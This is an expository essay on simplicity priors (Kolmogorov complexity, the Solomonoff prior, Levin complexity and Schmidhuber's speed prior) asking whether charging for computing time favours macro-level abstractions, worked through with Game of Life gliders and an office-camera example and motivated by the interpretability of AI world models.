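# Simplicity priors that charge for computing time, and whether they favour macro-level abstractions

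## What is a simplicity prior, and why does computing time matter to it?

A simplicity prior is a rule for weighing rival explanations of data. It treats each explanation as a computer program that produces the data, and gives shorter programs more initial weight. This formalises Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The best-known version, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, depends only on program length. Later versions, including Levin complexity and the speed prior, also penalise programs that take longer to run.

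Suppose a machine receives a stream of images from a camera in an office and has to find a short program that predicts later images. One candidate program simulates every particle in the room and calculates what light reaches the lens. Another describes some chairs and a few people, with rules for how they move and how they look from different sides. Both might predict well. Which one does a simplicity prior rank higher, and does the ranking change if the prior also penalises computing time?

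### Counting bits

To a computer, the camera's output is a long string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, however long it runs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) illustrate it in *Algorithmic Information Theory* with a row of 10,000 ones. A two-line loop can print them, and apart from a small fixed overhead, the program only has to contain the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The first 10,000 binary digits of π also have a short program, even though they look like noise. It consists of a fixed procedure for computing π and the same 14 bits to say where to stop.

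A sequence of ten thousand coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and prints it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than k bits. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

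The loop that prints ones does almost no work per digit, while the π program does a good deal of arithmetic, but K does not measure this difference.

A length in bits also depends on the programming language. The reference machine is the universal computer, or programming language, relative to which one measures program length and running time. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why the choice matters less than one might fear. Take LISP and Java. Somebody can write a Java compiler in LISP, and with that compiler in front, every Java program becomes a LISP program. So the LISP complexity of any string exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives

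$$|K_{\text{LISP}}(x) - K_{\text{Java}}(x)| \le C$$

with a constant C that does not depend on x. For a long enough string, C hardly matters.

How reassuring this is depends on the order of the choices, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction*. If one fixes two machines and then lets the string grow, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But if one picks the machines after fixing the string, the gap can be as large as one likes, because some machine has that string built in as a short command. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept this dependence and measure length relative to everything a predictor already has access to. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a one-line download command produces it on a computer with a network connection. The dependence matters greatly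 for the office camera, because on a machine whose language already includes a library of furniture models, describing a chair adds almost nothing to the length of a program.

K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short proof. If such a program existed, one could write a small program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But the small program is a description of that string and is far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can still approach K(x) from above by running all short programs side by side and noting whenever one halts with x. A shorter program may still be running, though, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. A hard limit on running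 time would remove this obstacle by making the search finite, though still impractically long.

Finding a program can take far longer than running it. A pseudorandom generator, a kind of algorithm used in much of cryptography, stretches a short secret seed into a long string. It runs fast, and the string's complexity is only about the length of the seed. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an observer with realistic computing power and no seed cannot tell the output from coin tosses. Levin complexity and the speed prior penalise the time a program takes to run, not the time needed to find it, so they can count a program as simple even if nobody could ever find it.

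### From lengths to probabilities

K picks out a single shortest program. The Solomonoff prior uses all of them. It gives each program p a weight of 2 to the power minus its length, and the probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that string:

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here U is the reference machine and |p| is the length of p in bits. Bédard illustrates this with a monkey typing random bits at a computer. The monkey types a given 20-bit program with probability 2⁻²⁰, and P(x) is the probability that what it types makes the machine print x. Each program has to mark its own end. Otherwise, a program that ignores the rest of its input would count again for every possible continuation, and the sum would be infinite. Solomonoff's first formulation had this flaw.

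Given data x, the probability that the next symbol is a is P(xa) divided by P(x). Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. One alternates 0 and 1 forever and takes 20 bits. The other alternates for ten digits and then prints ones forever, and it takes 35 bits because it has to contain the number ten and an extra instruction. The shorter program's weight is 2¹⁵ times larger, so under the prior the odds that the next digit is 0 are about 33,000 to 1.

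The prior also guarantees a limit on total prediction error. If some program of length L outputs the entire stream, that program's weight is always part of the sum, so P(x) never falls below $2^{-L}$, however long x grows. The surprise at each symbol is −log₂ of the probability that the prior gave it, so the total surprise can never exceed L bits. Sterkenburg proves a more general version, in which the rival programs issue probabilities instead of fixed digits. The prior's extra loss compared with any one of them stays below a constant.

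Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity deserves much credit for this guarantee. It holds because every candidate has some positive weight in the mixture, and he is unsure what Occam's razor adds. In the office camera example, if the particle program and the chair program make the same forecasts, no data can distinguish them, so any preference between them comes from the prior alone. The Solomonoff prior depends only on program length, so a program that needs a billion years for each image gets the same weight as an equally long one that needs a millisecond.

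### Models and leftovers

Real images contain noise, and no short program reproduces noise. The usual remedy is a two-part code: first a description of a model, then a description of the data that makes use of the model. For a model H and data x the total length is

$$L(H) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x \mid H)}$$

and the best model is the one that minimises the sum. Grünwald and Vitányi give astronomical observations as an example, where the law of gravity and its parameter settings make up the first part and the measurement errors the second.

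If a biased coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses, recording each toss separately takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code first states the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then identifies which of the possible sequences with 900 heads occurred, which takes about 464. The total is less than half the original length. Only the first 10 or so bits describe the model, and the rest describe chance variation that the model doesn't explain.

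The best two-part code is as short as K(x) up to a constant, so splitting the description this way adds little length. More than one model may reach the minimum, since putting the whole string into the model and leaving the second part empty can give an equally short total. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore choose the smallest model that reaches it. In the camera example, what matters is whether the model has variables for chairs and people. Sensor noise belongs in the second part under any sensible model.

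### The Game of Life and the glider

Offices are too complicated for exact statements, so it helps to have a toy world. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by one fixed local rule. The mathematician John Conway devised the most famous one, the Game of Life, in 1970. Its cells are squares on an endless sheet, each either live or dead, and each with eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step:

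- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and any other dead cell stays dead.

These two lines are the whole physics of the toy world. Among the patterns that arise from them is the glider, a group of five live cells that travels across the grid while keeping its shape:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
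. O . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . O .   O . O .   . . O .   . O . .   . . O .
O O O .   . O O .   O . O .   . . O O   . . . O
. . . .   . O . .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the leftmost cell of the third row die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

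Suppose a lone glider sits on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and somebody wants to know what the grid will look like 400 steps later. A micro-level model tracks the system's smallest parts and applies its basic laws to them. Here it applies the rule to every cell at every step, which takes 400 million updates. Updating only the 25 or so cells around the glider would reduce this to about 10,000. A macro-level model has variables that summarise many small parts, as temperature does for a gas. Here it stores the glider's position and which of its four shapes it currently has. It divides 400 by 4, adds 100 to the row and to the column, and draws the glider's five cells.

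The step from one model to the other is called a coarse-graining. It maps detailed states to fewer summary states and includes rules for how the summaries change. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for maps that work on cellular automata, and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes the condition they used. Summarising the initial state and then applying the new rules must give the same result as running the true rules and then summarising. The lone glider meets this condition exactly.

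The rule "move one cell diagonally every four steps" stops describing a glider when something gets in its way. Two colliding gliders can leave behind a stationary block or a blinker that flips back and forth, depending on how they meet, and the rule predicts neither. Some patterns have little regularity to summarise for a long time. The R-pentomino, which starts with five live cells like the glider, changes irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles, and emits six gliders along the way.

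Ruthenis (2025) notes in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* that a glider drifts across the cells, so no fixed set of cells is "the glider". A macro-level model therefore has to search the starting grid for the pattern, which takes both code and time. A model of the temperature of the air in a box needs no such search, because the temperature always summarises the same box.

The macro-level program is the longer of the two. The rule of Life fits in a few lines, but a program that predicts a crowded grid by tracking objects needs their shapes and speeds, a way to spot them, and a table of what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues argue similarly that an observer with unlimited computing power can simply run the rule, while one with limited power has to learn the different kinds of object, which makes its program longer. They have not proved that Life meets their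 formal definition of this effect, and they expect a proof to be difficult. Still, the trade-off is clear enough: the macro-level program is longer but runs faster. A prior that counts only length penalises it for the extra length without taking its speed into account.

### Why people who study AI care

Trained neural networks also seem to favour simplicity, which is why a theory about idealised programs might apply to them. Ebtekar and colleagues review what they call preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on the output of random programs with a time limit learned to approximate the method's predictions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs. Every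 real network also has a limited amount of computation for each prediction, so a penalty on computing time reflects a practical constraint on these systems.

Researchers want to know whether they could read the world model inside such a system, meaning the part that represents its surroundings and predicts how they will change. If the world model that the prior favours has variables for chairs, people and plans, a person who finds those variables can see what the system predicts. If it has other variables, researchers have to build a translation, perhaps by training a reporter to answer questions about what the world model represents. Checking the translation is hard because a wrong one may agree with the right one on every question whose answer people can verify.

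Ruthenis is optimistic that strong enough compression would produce something people can learn to read. His agenda rests on the idea that the shortest lossless description of our universe is a hierarchy of concepts, each simple given the ones below it. If the compressed model uses an alien language, he expects the shortest definition of that language, starting from one that people know, such as Python, to be a chain of small steps that a person can follow. His argument counts description length but not running time. In the Game of Life, counting only description length seems to favour the two-line rule over the catalogue of gliders.

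## With unlimited computing time, does the shortest program need objects or agents?

The shortest program probably doesn't need objects or agents, provided the data are rich enough that stating the laws of physics makes the program shorter overall. A program that contains the basic laws and the initial conditions already generates everything that happens later, including chairs, people and their plans. A separate description of chairs would lengthen the program by repeating information it already generates.

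In the Game of Life, the rule specifies what happens to a live cell and to a dead cell for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight, which takes 18 yes-or-no entries, or 18 bits. A random starting grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a million bits. Listing the next 1,000 steps cell by cell would take a billion bits, but a program that computes them from the rule and the starting grid needs little more than a million. Gliders will probably form along the way, but cataloguing them would not shorten the program, because it already determines where each one goes.

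Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, roughly estimates that the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, including some 20 measured constants, would fit into about ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes. The shortest version might be a tenth of that. Everything else, including chemistry, is "emergent", so it needs no code of its own. The estimate assumes that the two theories fit together, which is an open problem in physics. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, the program would take up 200,000 bytes, less than many phone photos.

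### Finding the camera inside the simulation

A simulated universe is not yet a prediction of what the office camera will record. Something has to pick out the camera and turn the particles around it into pixels. Hutter gives this job to a second program, s, which reads the observations off the universe that the first program, q, generates. Among all pairs that reproduce the data so far, he selects the one with the smallest total

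$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

Without the second term, the prior would favour absurd theories. A very short program can write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in a row. The resulting string contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe, but specifying where that record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself.

Finding an observer in an ordinary universe takes far fewer bits. Hutter sorts the stars by date of formation and estimates that about 3 × 10²² have ever existed, so specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits.

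That figure leaves out the test s needs to identify which clumps of particles are stars before it can sort them. It also leaves out the test for which clumps are people, which the last 33 bits presuppose. Both tests are macro-level variables, and the one for people would surely take far more than 111 bits. Hutter's alternative avoids them by giving the observer's coordinates in space and time. Even at the resolution of the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, four coordinates within the visible universe take only about 820 bits. The program s must still follow the camera as the Earth moves and convert electric charges in its sensor into zeros and ones. So s still needs a little macro-level description, but of the camera rather than the chairs or people in front of it.

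The length of s can change which theory wins. In Hutter's example, the Sun-centred model of the planets is simpler than the Earth-centred one, but astronomers observe from Earth, so its s has to include a conversion of coordinates. The Sun-centred model wins only if it saves more bits than the conversion adds. A model of the office in terms of furniture can have a short s because its variables are close to what the camera records. For a minute of footage of an empty room, "repeat the last image and add sensor noise" is almost certainly shorter than ten pages of physics.

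Over years of footage, chairs break, people argue, and somebody leaves a newspaper on the desk. The macro-level model needs more and more entries to cover such events, while the particle program stays the same length. Leaving the hard cases out of the macro-level model doesn't save bits, because Hutter's measure of an incomplete theory's length includes a table of everything the theory fails to predict.

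### Do higher levels compress history?

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* rests on the opposite view, that a hierarchy of concepts gives the shortest description. Ruthenis defended it in September 2025 in a post titled *Metaphysical Justifications*. His starting point is that the parts of a system share information. For two variables X and Y,

$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where H is the average number of bits needed to describe something and I is the overlap. Suppose a hundred thermometers in a room each give a ten-bit reading, and the first seven bits are the same on all of them. Listing the readings takes 1,000 bits. Stating the shared part once and then three bits per thermometer takes 307. In *Research Agenda* the higher-level variables do this at every level, so that no bit of information appears twice. Ruthenis would describe a history by first giving its high-level course, which follows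 simple laws of its own, and then adding corrections for the details.

A commenter replied that this fails if the lowest-level laws are very simple. In the thermometer example, a program that simulates the air computes all hundred readings from one starting state, so it contains no repetition to remove. Ruthenis's hierarchy is shorter than a list of states, but it would also have to be shorter than a program that generates them. Ruthenis, who had offered between $5 and $100 for criticism that changed his mind, valued this objection at $20 and also tried to answer it.

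His first answer was that structure might compress the initial conditions themselves. If the laws are reversible, one can describe a structured later state, say how much time has passed, and run the laws backwards to get the beginning. So the complexity of the starting state x₀ can't be much larger than that of any later state xₜ:

$$K(x_0) \le K(x_t) + K(t) + C$$

The inequality is correct, but as Ruthenis later conceded, it requires only one simple moment. A universe could start highly ordered and immediately dissolve into chaos, and its history would still have a short program, so the argument gives no reason to expect objects that last.

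The commenter suggested that constant random noise might change the answer. Suppose that in the Game of Life, after each step, every cell has one chance in a thousand of flipping. The rule and the starting grid then no longer determine the history, so an exact description has to record the flips, which takes about 11,400 bits per step for a million cells. A catalogue of gliders doesn't shorten that record, because the flips occur independently of what is on the grid. The noise adds the same bits to every exact description. Describing a noisy world in terms of robust, high-level structures therefore doesn't make the description shorter, though the commenter may well be right that those are the structures one finds there.

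Alternatively, the noise may only appear random. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a universe whose seemingly random events come from a short pseudorandom generator. The program for its history needs the generator's code but no record of individual events. Nobody has found such a generator behind quantum physics. If one exists, the shortest program is a few lines longer but still has no variables for objects.

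**Finite precision.** Ruthenis's most interesting answer concerns chaotic systems. For example, suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. Computing the result after 1,000 steps to ten binary digits therefore requires the first 1,010 binary digits of the starting number. A longer history needs a longer description of its beginning, so deterministic laws can act as though fresh random bits arrived at every step.

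Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, provide a formal setting for this idea. They group exact states into coarse ones, which follow probabilistic rules. The probability of moving from one coarse state to another is the fraction of exact states in the first that land in the second. This part of Ruthenis's answer seems right. But a coarse state here can be as fine as a particle's position rounded to the Planck length, so the argument so far yields randomness but not objects such as chairs. Ebtekar and Hutter even count it as an advantage that their measure of entropy requires no prior choice of macro-level variables.

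Ruthenis then argues that for a particular complex system to exist in the far future, many fine details of the present have to be exactly right. Naming the future system may therefore reveal more bits about the present than it takes to name it, which would make future objects a shorter way of writing down all those digits. He called the reasoning "pretty raw", and a counting argument weighs against it. If the laws give an outcome probability f, learning that it happened reveals log₂(1/f) bits about the starting digits. For example, when the laws make it nearly certain that stars will form, learning that they formed reveals almost nothing.

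An outcome saves bits only if it is easy to describe yet very improbable under the laws. Such outcomes are as rare as coin-toss sequences that a short program can produce. A saving of 20 bits occurs in fewer than one in a million histories.

Perhaps our universe is one of the rare exceptions, since Ruthenis argues that a preference for simple histories would favour universes with structure at many levels. But if the starting digits follow a simple pattern, a Solomonoff predictor could work out the exact states by observing the coarse ones, as the commenter pointed out. The resulting program would probably be shorter than one built from abstractions.

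The commenter also asked why one should count the bits of the whole history. *Meaningful Information* observes that in a string of fair coin tosses, almost certainly every bit is meaningless noise. One could leave such bits out and count only the model in the best two-part code, but this further weakens the case for objects. In a Game of Life with a random starting grid, the million bits for the grid go into the second part, and the model consists of the 18-bit rule with a loop to apply it. Gliders appear in neither part. The commenter also suggested a version of K with a memory limit, which might favour several levels of description but gives up the assumption of unlimited resources.

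### Averaging over microstates

The exchange was about complete histories, whereas the office camera records only the light that reaches one lens. This difference would be a serious problem for the particle program if it had to use even one bit for each air molecule. An office of 50 cubic metres contains about 10²⁷ air molecules, and a year of compressed video comes to something like 10¹⁴ bits. The program would then be trillions of times longer than the video, and far longer than a program based on a catalogue of furniture.

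But the program doesn't have to state the microstate, meaning the exact condition of every particle. It can average over all possible ones. Hutter gives the general form. Let Q(u) be the probability of universe u under the theory, and S(o|u) the probability that an observer in u records the data o. Then

$$P(o) = \sum_u S(o \mid u)\,Q(u)$$

The result is a two-part code in which Q and S together make up the model.

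To see what this saves, suppose that the laws and the program for reading the camera take L bits together, and that a microstate takes n bits. There are 2ⁿ microstates, and a fraction f of them lead to the images that the camera recorded. A program that writes out one of these microstates in full has weight $2^{-(L+n)}$. There are f · 2ⁿ such programs, so their combined weight is

$$f \cdot 2^n \cdot 2^{-(L+n)} = f \cdot 2^{-L}$$

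The total is L + log₂(1/f) bits, which doesn't depend on n, so it is the same whether the room contains a thousand molecules or 10²⁷. If nearly every microstate leads to the same images, f is close to 1 and the air adds almost nothing to the total.

The Solomonoff prior includes this sum by definition, since it adds the weights of all programs. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives a small example in which the sum changes the prediction. One 4-bit program predicts a 0, and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. The shortest program favours 0, but the weights are 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so the prior favours 1. The argument also works for K, which depends on only one program. That program can calculate the average and then use log₂(1/f) further bits, plus a small overhead, to specify the images that occurred.

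Such a program can predict images of a chair without having a variable for chairs. It starts with every microstate the theory allows, and each new image rules out most of them. After a few images of a chair, nearly all the remaining microstates contain matter in the shape of a chair, and in nearly all of those the matter is still there in the next image. Similarly, if somebody in the images walks towards the coffee machine every morning, the remaining microstates contain brains that produce that behaviour, so the program predicts it correctly without a variable for the person's goal.

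It is also very hard to beat on length. If the images come from these laws, with starting states as likely as Q makes them, then no other way of assigning probabilities gives a shorter code on average. A macro-level model can at best encode the data equally well, so its total length is shorter only if the model itself is shorter. Q does have to describe the starting conditions well. Almost no conceivable arrangements of matter contain an office, so if Q gave them all equal probability, f would be far too small. Physicists usually assume that the early universe was smooth and easy to describe, and the argument depends on something like that being true. Accidents of history, such as the language on a poster, also take bits to specify, but the macro-level model has to specify them too.

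A short program can need an enormous amount of computing time. Suppose a camera watches part of a Life grid but cannot see a block of 30 by 30 cells. A program of only a few lines can try every possible content of the block, run the rule on each, and discard those that contradict the images. But it has to run about 10²⁷¹ grids, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For the air in an office, the exponent itself would have about 27 digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reports that no finite intelligence, and not even an infinite one that is part of the world, could have enough computing power to predict the actual future of a world like ours. Because of chaos, even a small part of that world may be impossible to predict for a short time.

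The Solomonoff prior ignores computing time, so program length alone doesn't guarantee that the best model of a rich stream of data will have variables for objects or agents. Noise and partial data make it impossible to determine the exact microstate, so a macro-level model that forecasts from a few coarse variables may be almost as accurate as a full average over the possible microstates. But a short program can still compute that average if computing time is unlimited, and only a limit on computation would rule it out.

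## How do Levin complexity, the speed prior and related measures charge for time?

Levin complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the program with the smallest total:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to output x on the reference machine U. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the total, the same as lengthening the program by one bit. A million steps add about 20 bits and a billion add about 30.

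The Game of Life program that tries every possible content of a hidden block of 30 by 30 cells has to run 2⁹⁰⁰ grids, so its running time adds at least 900 bits to its Kt score. Writing one particular content of the block into the program would also add 900 bits. In general, trying every possibility adds about as many bits to a program's Kt score as stating the right one.

### Why the logarithm?

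The logarithm comes from a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. It suits problems where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a share $2^{-|p|}$ of the computing time, and checks whatever comes out. The shares never add up to more than 1, because each program marks its own end. A program that would need t steps by itself finishes when the whole search has taken

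$$\frac{t}{2^{-|p|}} = 2^{|p|}\,t = 2^{\,|p| + \log_2 t}$$

steps. The exponent is the quantity that Kt minimises.

Suppose three programs on an imaginary machine all output the same eight-bit string x. One finds x by brute force, one computes it from a formula, and one contains x and copies it out.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps by itself | Share of time | Finishes after | Length + log₂ time |
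|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 3 | 4,096 | 1/8 | 32,768 steps | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Formula | 5 | 64 | 1/32 | 2,048 steps | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Copy | 10 | 16 | 1/1,024 | 16,384 steps | 10 + 4 = 14 |

The formula finishes first, so Kt(x) is 11 bits. K(x) is 3 bits, because K ignores the 4,096 steps that the brute-force program takes.

A real computer has to run the programs in turn. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that does this in rounds. In a round with a budget of $T$ steps, each program $p$ runs from the beginning for $T \cdot 2^{-|p|}$ steps, and the budget then doubles. If $T$ is the last budget, all the rounds together take fewer than $2T$ steps. The successful program did not finish in the previous round, so its running time $t$ is more than half of its final allowance. The whole search therefore takes fewer than $4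 \cdot 2^{|p|}\,t$ steps. Taking turns adds at most two bits to the exponent.

The running time t must include the time taken to check the answer. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that an arbitrary program may output anything, so the method is useful only when checking is fast.

*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin 2026; published in *Information and Control* in 1984) gives another reason for the definition. An algorithm can list all strings with Kt equal to n in about 2ⁿ steps, with Kt measured in bits (Levin uses natural logarithms). Up to a constant factor, no smaller measure allows such a list.

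Unlike K, Kt is computable. Suppose a search has found a program whose length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 11 bits. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than 11 bits and finish within 2¹¹ steps, so there are finitely many runs to check. The number of runs grows exponentially with this total. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) report in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that, as of October 2026, nobody had proved that Kt can't be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

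The time penalty also depends on the reference machine. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), an efficient universal machine may slow down a program that runs for t steps by a factor of about log t. For a program that takes 2⁶⁴ steps, this adds only about 6 bits to Kt. But some simple machines need about t² steps to simulate t steps of a more efficient one. If such a machine were the reference, each doubling of the running time on the more efficient machine would add two bits to Kt instead of one.

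### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Kt depends on a single program, whereas the speed prior adds up the contributions of all of them, as the Solomonoff prior does. Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 2002 and based it on an algorithm called FAST. Schmidhuber describes FAST as Levin search without a goal, since it runs every program and prints whatever comes out. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps:

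- in phase 1, each one-bit program runs for one step;
- in phase 2, each one-bit program runs for two steps and each two-bit program for one;
- in phase 3, one-bit programs run for four steps, two-bit programs for two, and three-bit programs for one.

Every phase starts again from the beginning, but this wastes little time overall because each phase takes about twice as long as the previous one. In the example above, the formula first finishes in phase 11, when its allowance reaches 64 steps. The copying program finishes in phase 14 and the brute-force program in phase 15. So x first appears in the phase whose number is Kt(x), rounded up.

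FAST produces each computable string as quickly as that string's fastest program, apart from a constant factor. For example, it produces a string of n ones in a number of steps proportional to n, whereas an algorithm that lists all strings in order of length needs about n·2ⁿ steps to reach it.

Schmidhuber then postulates that all the data FAST cannot compute within time t should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, he halves the weight from phase to phase:

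$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The inner sum covers the programs that output a string beginning with x in phase i.

One can also sample from this prior by tossing a coin. One tosses it until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, lets the machine run for at most 2ⁱ steps. Whenever the machine needs another bit of the program, one tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the limit. Long programs are unlikely because every bit has to come up right and each one halves the time available.

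Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this observation into a formula. A program with running time t first finishes in phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up. That phase contributes about $2^{-(|p| + \log_2 t)} \cdot 2^{-|p|}$, and all later phases together add the same amount again. Up to a constant factor, then,

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

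Filan and colleagues also propose a variant that uses the cost from Kt directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Schmidhuber's original speed prior thus weighs length twice as heavily as the Kt-based variant does, which makes it more lenient towards slow programs relative to long ones. To make up for one extra bit of length, a program has to run four times as fast under the original prior but only twice as fast under the variant.

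| Program | Solomonoff prior | Kt-based speed prior | Original speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (3 bits, 4,096 steps) | 2⁻³ | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻¹⁸ |
| Formula (5 bits, 64 steps) | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻¹¹ | 2⁻¹⁶ |
| Copy (10 bits, 16 steps) | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴ | 2⁻²⁴ |

Both speed priors favour the formula, while the Solomonoff prior favours brute force. The copying program has twice the weight of the brute-force program under the Kt-based speed prior, but one sixty-fourth of its weight under the original speed prior.

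### What the speed priors guarantee

Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate, and for the Kt-based prior the proof is short. Let Cₜ contain the shortest strings that no program can output within t steps, so that every string that takes longer begins with one of them. Any program for a string in Cₜ has a weight below $2^{-|p|}/t$. The terms $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1, and therefore

$$\sum_{x \in C_t} S_{Kt}(x) \le \frac{1}{t}$$

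All data that take more than a billion steps to compute share at most a billionth of the total probability.

Schmidhuber applies the postulate to the history of the universe and concludes that the probability of its lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ. This is an odd result for a preference for simplicity. The prior penalises a longer history merely for being long, because it takes more time to compute even if every step is easy. This penalty matters less when comparing two models of the same data, because both have to produce the same number of images.

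**The relative weight of slow programs shrinks toward zero.** Suppose one program outputs the first n symbols of a sequence within n steps, and others need at least n² steps. Filan and colleagues' proof implies that the ratio of the slow programs' total weight to that of the fast ones is at most $2^{|p|}/n$, where |p| is the length of the fast program in bits. If the fast program has 20 bits, this bound falls to about one in a thousand after a billion symbols. If it has 1,000 bits, the bound is useless until n exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which no real data stream will reach. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a fast but complicated model will outweigh slow ones in practice.

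**The Kt-based prior predicts nearly as well as the Solomonoff prior.** Suppose a program p outputs the whole stream and takes n² steps for the first n symbols. Its weight in the Kt-based prior is $2^{-|p|}/n^2$, so the total surprise over n symbols is at most |p| + 2 log₂ n bits, compared with |p| bits under the Solomonoff prior. For a million symbols, the time penalty raises the limit by only about 40 bits.

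A similar result covers noisy sources, provided they are estimable in polynomial time. This means that a polynomial-time program can calculate the probability of any string up to a constant factor. Let Lμ be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and L the expected loss of one that uses the Kt-based prior. After n predictions,

$$L - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}$$

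where Dₙ grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For example, if Dₙ is 20 and the informed predictor expects to make 10,000 mistakes, the other expects at most 934 more.

Filan and colleagues prove that the original speed prior also makes only about log n mistakes on sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. They have no such proof for noisy data, and they suspect that the result is false in that case. A program that reproduces 1,000 coin tosses needs about 1,000 bits to specify them, and the original prior penalizes each bit twice. The error term in the proof then grows with the amount of noise instead of with log n. This problem applies to the office camera because its images contain sensor noise.

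**The original prior takes less time to compute than the Kt-based prior.** Filan and colleagues give a method that approximates the original prior in time exponential in $n$, the length of the string. Their method for the Kt-based prior takes doubly exponential time, roughly $2^{2^n}$. The difference comes from long programs. After $k$ phases of FAST, everything still missing from the original prior adds up to at most $2^{-k}$. In the Kt-based prior, programs of $k+1$ bits could still add up to $1/(k+1)$, because there are $2^{k+1}$ of them and each might finish as soon as the machine has read it. The method therefore needs far more phases before the remainder is negligible.

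If a program $p$ can compute the sequence in polynomial time, evaluating the original prior takes polynomial time, while evaluating the Kt-based prior takes exponential time. The polynomial time still includes a factor of $2^{2|p|}$, however, which is $2^{200}$ for a 100-bit program.

No method can approximate either prior closely in polynomial time on all strings. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the symbol that the prior makes less likely. Because the sequence is computable in polynomial time, predictions from the prior should be wrong on only about log n of its first n symbols. But by construction every prediction would be wrong, which is a contradiction.

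With a very small programming language, one can run all the short programs. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this for a language with five instructions. It calculates ideal predictions using both length-only and time-penalised weights, and tests language models against those predictions.

### Hard limits, circuits and logical depth

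A time bound excludes slow programs altogether instead of charging them more. The usual measure of this kind is

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

In the three-program example, a limit of 20 steps allows only the copying program, so the complexity of x is 10 bits. It falls to 5 bits with a limit of 100 steps and to 3 bits with 5,000. Levin complexity, Kt(x), is the smallest value of Kᵗ(x) + log₂ t over all possible limits t. Like Kᵗ(x), Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity uses a hard time limit. It is the length of the program in the shortest two-part code within that limit.

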